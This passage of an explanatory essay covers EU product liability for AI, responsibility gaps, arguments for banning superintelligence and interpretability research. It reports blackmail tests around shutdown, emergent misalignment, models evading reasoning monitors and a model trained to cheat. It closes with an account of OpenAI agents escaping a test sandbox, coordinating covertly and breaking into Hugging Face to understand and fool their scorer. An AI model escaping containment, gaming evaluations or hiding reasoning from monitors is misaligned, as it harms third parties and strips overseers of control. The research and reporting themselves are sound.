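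The court must also presume some things in the claimant's favour, unless the defendant proves otherwise.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the harm | Defect |
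| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The family could first argue that a cleaning robot that drives into a parked stroller has obviously malfunctioned. The example in the directive's recitals, the introductory notes explaining its purpose, is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A court might think that hitting a camouflaged stroller is a less obvious malfunction, since people sometimes walk into things that blend into the background.

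The last presumption in the table would then matter most. The recitals of the text that the Council of the European Union published in 2024 give machine learning as an example of technology that can make proof excessively difficult. Under them, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system's characteristics make the cause hard to establish. She only has to argue that the difficulty exists and show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely played a role in the accident.

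Suppose the family's expert thinks there is a 70% chance that the robot failed to detect a stationary stroller and a 30% chance that the stroller rolled. In a country whose courts normally require near certainty, the family would lose. Under the directive, the court could presume that the robot was defective and caused the injury. The manufacturer could still win by producing footage of the stroller rolling, but no longer merely because nobody can explain the network.

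The recitals describe this as easing the claimant's burden "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". The manufacturer does not have to prove from the outset that its robot was safe, but it loses if the claimant shows that a defect is likely and neither side can learn more. This gives the manufacturer a reason to investigate its own systems.

European judges had already moved in this direction. According to Chambers' *Defective by design*, the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that courts could treat a pacemaker as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the patient's own pacemaker was faulty. In a 2017 vaccine case, it allowed national courts to infer a defect and its effects from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without a scientific consensus. The pacemaker ruling means that victims, as well as companies, can use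 evidence about outcomes. It should suit robots that run identical software, because the fleet's collision record is evidence about each robot.

### What a manufacturer can say in its defence

Under the directive, the family could sue the robot's manufacturer, the maker of a defective component, or both. If both are liable, the family can recover the full amount from either and leave the companies to divide the cost. The family therefore doesn't need to work out which company's engineers made the decisive mistake. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable too.

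A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect came from software or updates that it still controls, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The recitals also make it liable for harm from a product that it designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour. Matthias thought that such unpredictability removed the manufacturer's responsibility, but his argument was about blame, and the directive requires the manufacturer to pay compensation even if it was not at fault.

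A company also cannot protect itself with a long list of warnings. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The manufacturer would also remain liable if vandals used stickers to fool the robot, provided the robot was easier to fool than people could reasonably expect.

The most important defence for opaque systems frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product would not have revealed the defect. A defect in this law is a lack of safety, which people can discover without finding the mechanism behind it. The defence should therefore fail if photographs of strollers in front of patterned banners would have exposed the problem, even if, as a company might argue, nobody can inspect a neural network for mistakes of this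 kind.

The defence is more plausible for a failure that depends on a combination of light, pattern and angle that no reasonable tests would have included. If it succeeds, the victim gets nothing under the directive, although she did nothing wrong. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that an expert group set up by the European Commission wanted to exclude the defence for systems that keep learning while in use. The directive instead lets member states exclude it for particular types of product if they can justify this in the public interest.

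Some victims will also lose their claims because the product was not defective. A driverless car might be much safer than human drivers and still kill a pedestrian in a situation that no reasonable design could have handled. Simpson and Müller thought someone might owe compensation for harm within the tolerance level, but the directive gives victims no right to it. The pedestrian's family would have to rely on motor insurance or another national scheme.

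### Missing logs

All these rules work better if the machine has kept records. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and requires their providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. According to the recitals to the product directive, a product is presumed defective if it lacks logging equipment that the law requires. A manufacturer would therefore gain little in court by leaving that equipment out.

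But the logging duties will take effect later than the liability rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act itself, such as safety systems for road traffic or the gas supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

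The cleaning robot would probably be covered by machinery law instead. The same regulation exempted machinery from the AI Act's main requirements and required the European Commission to add equivalent ones, including rules on logs, to machinery law. These are also due to apply by 2 August 2028.

Disclosure is only a partial substitute for traceability, because a court can order a company to hand over only evidence that it has. A court applying the new directive could have presumed a defect when Tesla failed to produce the Florida crash file, even if the failure was an honest mistake. A company whose car had never created the file might have been better off. The lack of a record could help a victim show that proof was excessively difficult, but she would still need other evidence that a defect was likely.

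The gap will also last beyond 2028 for some AI systems. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### Claims that the directive leaves out

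The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. April, the job applicant whom a biased system rejected, could not claim under it, because it does not cover losing the chance of a job. The stroller's owner normally could not use it against the city for installing an update late, because the city did not make the robot. Both would need to base their claims on fault or on another law, such as anti-discrimination law.

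A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims over damage caused by AI systems, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's failure to take proper care had led to the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own rules of evidence therefore still apply to fault-based claims.

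### Why the producer should pay

The philosophical case for making producers pay without proof of fault is older than modern machine learning. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum identified four things that let people avoid answering for harm from computers: responsibility is spread across many people (the problem of many hands), people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while denying liability for what it does.

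Nissenbaum recommended strict liability partly because it doesn't require finding one careless person among the many who worked on a system. Producers are usually best placed to make software safer, and they will take more care if they have to pay when it fails. She was writing mainly about programs that people could read, but her argument applies equally well to neural networks, because a producer can choose the training data, the tests and the conditions of use even if it can't explain what the network does.

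The directive follows part of this advice. It does not require proof of fault, but it does require a defect, which brings back some of the difficulty that Nissenbaum wanted to avoid. Full strict liability would be simpler for victims. But Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that a user or operator who had to pay in every case would probably sue the supplier to recover the money, and would then have to prove fault or a defect. Full strict liability still seems an improvement, because a city or cleaning company can afford an expert more easily than the parents of an injured baby.

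Nissenbaum also distinguished liability, which concerns what the victim needs, from accountability, which concerns what people did and whether they should answer for it. An insurer can compensate the victim in full even if the engineers who ignored a warning never have to explain themselves.

### Blame that money does not settle

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, cites a European Commission report that distinguishes five responsibility gaps. There may be nobody to explain the harm in public, nobody to blame, nobody to pay, nobody with a duty to prevent the harm, and nobody inclined to take responsibility. The product directive deals mainly with payment. Disclosure may also produce some explanation, but companies can avoid much of it by settling out of court, as Uber did with Elaine Herzberg's family.

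In 2016 Danaher described a "retribution gap". People who suffer a serious wrong often want to see someone punished for it, and some philosophers think that punishing wrongdoers is good in itself. If a robot causes the harm, there may be nobody who deserves punishment. People may then wrongly punish whoever is nearest, like the operator in Elish's "moral crumple zone".

The philosopher Daniel Tigard replies that there is no gap. In his view, people should blame whoever can fairly be blamed, and if nobody can, the demand for blame is a mistake and nothing is missing when it goes unmet. This is a good answer to the idea that a victim is wronged whenever nobody is punished. It is less helpful as a prediction, because people may still want punishment after being told that nobody deserves it.

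Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, regards legal liability as a workaround that leaves the moral question unanswered. He argues that developers may not be blameworthy for what an autonomous system does, but they still have a special duty to take responsibility for it because the system is so closely connected to their own work. A developer could meet this duty by admitting the company's part in the harm, explaining what is known and helping to prevent a repetition. This would give a victim much of what she might reasonably want from blame, though it would not satisfy someone who wants the developer to suffer. The law also can't easily compel a developer to be sincere.

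### Whether some gaps are worth having

Danaher has since argued that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap because many moral choices are tragic. In a tragic choice, every option sacrifices something that matters and leaves the person who chose with a sense of having done wrong. Suppose a doctor has time to save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80. She can estimate how many years of healthy life each choice would save, but the estimate doesn't remove her duty to the patient she lets die.

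Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can convince themselves that a choice was not really tragic, make it and live with the psychological consequences, or hand it to somebody else, who then has to bear the burden. Handing the choice to a machine creates less of a burden, because a machine that allocates ventilators feels no distress afterwards. People can enjoy this benefit only if they don't insist on finding someone to blame for every allocation. Danaher stresses that his argument applies only to some cases, and that some machine designs would make tragic choices more burdensome.

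Somebody has to design the machine, and a committee that tells it to favour younger patients has made the doctor's choice in advance, for thousands of people. Danaher's argument still partly holds, since a committee that sets a general rule may find the choice easier to bear than a doctor who has met both patients. But the committee should have to defend the rule, as Vredenburgh would require of any institution with such power over people.

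His argument also gives little support to opaque systems. The relief comes from not having to choose, and a simple readable rule or a lottery could provide that too. When a cleaning robot fails to notice a stroller, there is no conflict between duties, so the gap does not spare anyone a painful choice.

### When nobody can be found

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further than Danaher in the other direction, arguing that some arrangements of people, institutions and AI systems make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries. They analysed 15 papers, then re-examined 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 of them technical specialists and the rest mostly lawyers and researchers. From these they derived 20 conditions that can prevent accountability, such as opacity, responsibility spread too thinly, and people who benefit from the lack of an answer.

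Nguyen and colleagues then applied their list of 20 conditions to OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out long tasks with little supervision. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent submitted a change to a software project, and a volunteer who maintained the project rejected it. The agent responded by attacking him publicly. It used an invented human identity, and the person running it could not be identified. They found 17 of the 20 conditions in this case.

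That number is weak evidence, because the researchers wrote the questions, chose a striking case and judged the answers themselves, and because interviews mainly show what professionals believe. But the case does show a limit of product liability. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and it doesn't cover damage to someone's reputation. A victim also can't sue an operator if nobody can find them.

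Nguyen and colleagues themselves say that accountability is impossible only under the current arrangement. Lawmakers could change that by requiring an agent's operator to register, or by making the hosting service liable if it can't name the operator. The product directive already has a similar rule for ordinary goods. If a victim cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor who fails to name one within a month becomes liable instead. The impossibility described in the study may therefore result from decisions that people can reverse, much as Johnson and Noorman argued about weapons.

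### Harm that no company could pay for

Compensation also depends on the defendant having enough money. The directive forbids member states from capping a manufacturer's liability, but a company that owes more than it owns goes bankrupt, and the remaining victims get nothing from it. Member states may set up funds for these victims but don't have to.

A company can lose no more than its assets, however much harm it causes, and this also weakens its reason to be careful. Suppose a company worth €1 billion runs a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing €100 billion of harm. A safety measure that halves the chance would cost €10 million a year and prevent an average of €50 million of harm a year. But it would reduce the company's expected losses by only €500,000 a year, so a company that considered only money would not pay for it.

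Compulsory insurance is the usual answer. The directive excludes nuclear accidents covered by international conventions. Those conventions generally make a plant's operator liable without fault and require it to hold insurance, and governments provide some of the money for larger accidents. An insurer that might have to pay €20 billion would also have a strong reason to check the operator's precautions. To set a price, however, the insurer needs some idea of the risk, and it may have little to base one on if that kind of accident has never led to a claim and nobody can explain how the system works.

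The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay more for small accidents that could easily have been disasters. If a system does €1 million of harm in an incident that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing €100 billion of harm, a court could add €100 million to the damages. The company would then have to pay for the risk while it still had the money, which would restore some of its incentive to prevent disasters, provided that a warning accident came first. But the court would have to estimate how close the incident came to being much worse, which is difficult without tracing at least part of the mechanism. European product liability law offers no such extra damages, since it compensates people only for harm they have suffered.

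Insurance and extra damages would not compensate the victims of a disaster that exhausted every fund or left few people alive to claim. The general argument for permitting machines whose behaviour cannot be traced to its causes depends on there being a remedy for the people they harm, and liability cannot provide that remedy for machines capable of harm on this scale.

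## Calls to stop building AI models that nobody can explain

Harm that would leave nobody alive to compensate has to be prevented, and some researchers think the only reliable way to do that is not to build AI models that could cause it. They mean models far more capable than today's. They think a ban on using such a model would come too late, because it might do harm while its developers were still training or testing it. Developers also take this possibility seriously. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of its model GPT-6 Astra, describes isolating such models more strictly during development and evaluating them before the company's own staff can use them.

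### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known case for a ban is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They want nobody to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including science and war. Their argument, much of which also appears in MIRI's *The Problem*, starts from four premises.

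1. Developers grow AI models by training them and do not design what is inside.
2. Nobody can say what drives the resulting behaviour.
3. Good behaviour in tests does not settle how a more capable model will behave.
4. The first serious failure of a superintelligence may be irreversible.

Few experts dispute the premise that nobody can explain these AI models. Language models, for example, are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. In Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares a language model to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around without knowing how it works.

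*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the book's online supplement, supports the second premise by contrasting language models with the chess computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue's engineers could have said exactly what every number inside it meant, but nobody understands a language model nearly that well. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability research is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be.

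Two arguments support the third premise. The first is that a capable model may behave well only because it is being observed. MIRI compares testing such a model to judging whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. The second is that training rewards behaviour, so it may produce a model that pursues something merely correlated with what its developers wanted. People evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food, which served them well until they invented junk food. A model might similarly behave as intended until it becomes capable enough to find ways of pursuing its goal that its developers did not want.

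Yudkowsky and Soares will not rely on learning from accidents because of the fourth premise. Boeing could redesign the 787's battery because the first failures killed nobody and left investigators with evidence to study. MIRI argues that developers will have to solve many of the problems of superintelligence on the "first critical try", because those problems do not appear in weaker models.

MIRI needs more than these premises to conclude that everyone would die, so it adds two. The first is that an AI able to complete long, difficult tasks must keep pursuing goals despite obstacles. The second is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who might change the goal or switch the AI off. Its leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively.

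Critics have focused on this further step. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a hostile AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. Collier complains in *More Was Possible* that the book does not fully explain some of its premises. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, but suggest that it contains less evidence than readers would expect from its title.

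The objections weaken the 90% figure. They do less to weaken the case for refusing permission, because someone who put the chance of extinction at 2% could accept all four premises and still think the risk far too high.

### Explanation, proof of safety and consent

Opacity is one of Yudkowsky and Soares's premises, but they would not permit a superintelligence merely because someone had explained it. The supplement calls understanding an enormous help but not a full solution. MIRI does not expect a model to have a separate "badness" circuit that developers could find and remove, because the same persistence that makes a model useful would also make it dangerous. Training a model to avoid suspicious internal patterns might only make those patterns harder to detect. Yudkowsky and Soares require proof of safety, and tracing the mechanism is at most one step towards it.

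In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that some decisions of an advanced AI can have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible to people. A complete description of a network with billions of weights would be accurate, but nobody could follow it, and any summary short enough to follow would leave something out. He also argues that people cannot fully control a system more intelligent than they are. If he is right, requiring developers to fully explain and control a superintelligence before building it would permanently ban it.

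However, engineers rarely need a complete explanation. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar point about a car's differential, which lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Someone who asks how it works wants to hear about the gears, not quantum fields. A summary of a neural network could likewise omit nearly everything and still explain a dangerous behaviour. But it is hard to know that the summary left out nothing dangerous, so Yampolskiy's argument gives more reason to doubt guarantees of safety than to doubt that useful explanations are possible.

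In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It asks for a ban on superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed it could be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported building it, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition on superintelligence*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people had signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates.

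The statement does not mention explanation. Its first condition is enough evidence of safety to convince most scientists, who might or might not insist on knowing the mechanism. The second is public consent, which people could withhold even if every scientist thought the machine safe. This condition addresses a complaint raised about tests of driverless cars, in which pedestrians never agreed to take part. But a vote in one country would not give the consent of people in other countries, whom a superintelligence could also put at risk.

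### Whether explanation can catch up

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he accepts most of the first two premises and calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work. He concludes that this calls for faster research into how models work rather than a halt to building them.

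His optimism comes from the field's recent history. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found single artificial neurons in image-recognition networks that responded to wheels or cars. Language models were harder to interpret because most of their neurons respond to a mix of unrelated concepts. A technique called a sparse autoencoder partly solves this by finding combinations of neurons, known as features, that each correspond to a concept a person can recognise. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model. They also traced some of the paths between features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin.

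Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, so 30 million would be about 3% of them. But he was willing to bet that within five to ten years interpretability would work like an MRI scan, revealing a wide range of faults in even very advanced models. Anthropic's goal was to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

He also wrote that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Such systems could therefore arrive years before the scan that is supposed to make them acceptable. Amodei describes this as a race, and to help interpretability win it he proposes more research, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which might give democracies a year or two to spare. He opposed mandating scans by law at that stage because nobody could yet say what the law should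 require.

If Amodei's timetable is right, it is at least as good a reason to wait for the scan as to go ahead without it. He goes ahead because he thinks people can steer the technology but can't stop it.

### The costs of a ban and the difficulty of enforcing one

Amodei expects that if the United States and China approach powerful AI at the same time, rivalry will make any slowdown essentially impossible. If one country stopped alone, someone less careful might build the first superintelligence.

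Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty under which governments would monitor large collections of advanced chips. Training the most capable models takes many of these chips, in data centres that are hard to hide. Amodei's proposal assumes that governments can control where the chips go, which makes it harder for him to say that a ban could never work. But denying chips to a rival is easier than persuading it to accept inspectors. Any limit on computing power would also need regular tightening as model designs become more efficient. In some studies one recent design, the looped transformer, matched standard models with 50% to 90% less computing power, according to Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (2026).

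A successful ban would also delay any benefits of superintelligence. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year ban would lead to 60 million preventable deaths. If building it now has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and ten years of safety research would halve that chance, the ban would save 400 million lives on average. If the research only reduced the risk from 1% to 0.9%, the ban would save 8 million, far fewer than the 60 million lost. To save more lives than it lost, the ban would have to reduce the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points.

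The case for waiting therefore depends on how much safer the world could make superintelligence in the meantime. Someone who shares Yampolskiy's view that the limits are permanent would expect little from the research, though such a person could still favour a permanent ban. The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would make extinction far worse. It may also overstate how many deaths waiting would cause, since the Statement on Superintelligence would leave narrower AI tools legal and those might prevent many of the same deaths.

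### Judging present models by their record

One position is that people can judge the models companies sell now as they judge drugs or driverless cars, by testing each one, restricting its uses and watching how it behaves. OpenAI released Astra largely on such grounds. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added automatic monitoring wherever outside customers let the model operate software tools.

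That evidence is relevant, although the company gathered it about its own product. It also mostly compares new models with earlier ones, and a model that misbehaves half as often as the last one can still misbehave too often. Defenders of this position can accept Yudkowsky and Soares's third premise as a reason to test every new model afresh. But if the danger appears suddenly, the test that reveals it might cause the disaster, so developers who rely on testing need a way to know beforehand when to stop building.

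### A fault traced and removed

Interpretability researchers can sometimes find the cause of a model's mistake. Many language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, researchers at the laboratory Transluce looked at which parts of a small model became active when it answered. Some of the most active parts had previously responded to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly.

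A case from 2025 involved more dangerous behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained, or fine-tuned, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then misbehaved in about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, for instance by giving malicious advice or recommending that AI enslave humanity. Training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the user in the examples requested it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

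In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI then looked for the mechanism. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into features, and found which had become more active after the fine-tuning. One of these responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. To test whether it caused the misbehaviour, they changed it directly. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned model misbehave less. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

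The researchers did trace the mechanism here, and they explained far more than anyone could about the warehouse robot. But they knew which training had caused the trouble and had an unaffected copy of the model for comparison, two advantages that investigators of an ordinary accident usually lack. It remains unclear exactly why examples of insecure code strengthened that feature. Someone could also have tried the harmless examples without finding the feature, much as Boeing made its battery safer without learning why it had failed.

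### Words that a model has not written

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to look inside a model that takes fewer resources, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their method aims to detect concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may never write.

A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each position in the text it holds a long list of numbers, which every layer updates, and it uses the final list to score possible next words. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the list at a given layer would alter the final lists at that position and later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand sample texts to get a table of numbers, J, for each layer. Given the list h at that layer, their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates

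lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)).

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for turning a final list into scores for words, and softmax converts those scores into shares that add up to 1. The result ranks the words that h tends, on average, to make the model write at some point. In one test the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. It wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

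The researchers also tested whether these words affect what the model does. They asked it to think of a sport, saw "soccer" in the lens, replaced the numbers for soccer with those for rugby, and got the answer "rugby". Across fourteen categories, such as countries and animals, this kind of swap put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the model with people, who can describe a plan to go shopping but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

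One experiment bears on whether tests can show that a model is safe. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that he intends to shut it down that day. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. If the runs were independent, the formula used for injury-free robots would put the rate of blackmail below about 1.7%, with 95% confidence. But the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%.

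The clean record therefore depended partly on the model recognising that it was being tested, as one would expect from Yudkowsky and Soares's third premise. But the altered model still refused in the great majority of runs, usually on ethical grounds. The 7% is not an estimate of what the model would do in a real office, because suppressing part of a network may disturb it in other ways.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tasks, and whose misbehaviour had spread to other activities. Later safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when programming. On ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" as the model began its answer. Safety training weakened these signs but did not remove them. Unlike the repair of GPT-4o, this one was incomplete,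 though someone who had only talked to the model might have thought it had worked.

The method can identify only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. It doesn't show how those concepts relate to one another, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" might not reveal what the model is doing with them. Some lists make no sense to anyone, and the method finds little that people can read in roughly the first third of the model's layers. Well-practised behaviour can also bypass the part of the model that the method detects. In the tests on deliberately corrupted models, the researchers knew what the fault was and could count relevant words. They consider the method useful for monitoring but don't claim it is sufficient.

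### Written reasoning as evidence of causes

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is the most accessible evidence of a model's reasons, since anyone who can read can check it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that investigators relied on it to reconstruct a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on the company Hugging Face.

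However, a model's written reasoning is not a record of the process that produced its answer. Shoppers who chose stockings by their position sincerely cited quality, and a model's stated reasons can be wrong in a similar way. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that reasoning in English helps less than people might hope and already shows signs of being unfaithful to the model's actual reasoning. A model's words can also leave out something that the Jacobian lens detects. When Gurnee and colleagues made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer with an option it had previously rejected, the lens showed "BUT", yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option.

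In other tasks the model does seem to rely on its written steps. Suppressing the concepts that the lens detects made the model much worse at solving arithmetic problems directly, but reduced its performance far less when it wrote out its working. The researchers think the model used the written text to store what it would otherwise have had to hold internally. A monitor can learn most from written reasoning when the task is too hard for the model to do without it.

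OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning, was less likely to write anything incriminating, and could sometimes evade monitoring when testers instructed it to. OpenAI still judged Astra the better behaved of the two, but said the findings showed the importance of auditing methods that do not depend on written reasoning.

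Part of Astra also uses the looped design. A looped model repeatedly passes its calculations through the same layers without producing text in between, so some of its reasoning is never written out. OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning readable. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to such designs. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

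### What an adequate answer would be

An adequate explanation of a particular fault would identify its internal cause well enough for investigators to predict when the fault will recur, remove it, and confirm that it is gone. The work on GPT-4o comes fairly close. Explaining a whole model adequately is harder, because its developers must also show that it has no other serious faults, including ones nobody has thought to look for.

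Nobody seems to have stated a clear threshold that a model could pass or fail. The Statement on Superintelligence does not define a broad consensus or specify who would measure it. Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most problems does not define "reliably" or "most", and a method could detect most problems but miss the one that mattered. Yudkowsky and Soares guess how far the field has to go but offer no test for whether it has succeeded. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the effects of AI and used to work at OpenAI, has urged Pachocki to help create an industry standard for readable reasoning. Kokotajlo told him that the standard would need "thoughtful technical specifications", which have not yet been written.

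A testable threshold is at least conceivable. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. A regulator could turn this into a test by having outsiders plant faults in copies of a new model and asking auditors to find them without being told what they are. If the auditors found all of 60 planted faults, the regulator could be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 5% of faults of that kind.

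That might be good enough for a model that answers customers' questions. But if one superintelligence in ten had a catastrophic fault, and auditors missed 5% of those faults, about one project in 200 would pass the audit and end in catastrophe. To show with the same confidence that the risk was no more than one in a million, auditors would have to find about 300,000 planted faults without missing any. Even then, the result would apply only if real faults were as easy to find as planted ones, and a fault that arose in training might not resemble anything people would think to plant.

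## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the terms on which OpenAI resumed training

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can cause harm if the model escapes the test environment. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was measuring how well they could attack software. Nobody had told them to break in. In September, another OpenAI model reached the internet without permission during training, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until October.

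The models in the July test worked as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it ran the test, called ExploitGym, in a sandbox, an isolated environment. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents found flaws in software they all shared and used them to reach the internet, where they found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

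### Finding the source

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It knew the intruder was an autonomous AI agent but not which model the agent used. Its investigators rebuilt a timeline of about 17,600 logged events. The safeguards on commercial AI models could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model it could run on its own hardware.

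OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's staff received an alert about unusual activity in the company's own systems. The activity had played no part in the attack, but the alert led them to files containing Hugging Face login details. When OpenAI asked about these on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found an address belonging to OpenAI. The two companies identified the source by comparing their records, nine days after the intrusion began.

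OpenAI could have started investigating much earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other in the shared software, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed both. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged the agents in the ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared software crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the software and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

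Once the companies knew where to look, they could trace the events in detail, sometimes to the minute. Finding everything else the agents had done took longer. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### What the agents were trying to do

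OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

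In an ExploitGym task, an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI concluded that the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers.

METR concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they no longer needed an answer key. But they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, and understanding how it worked would have helped them to fool it. METR believes that OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

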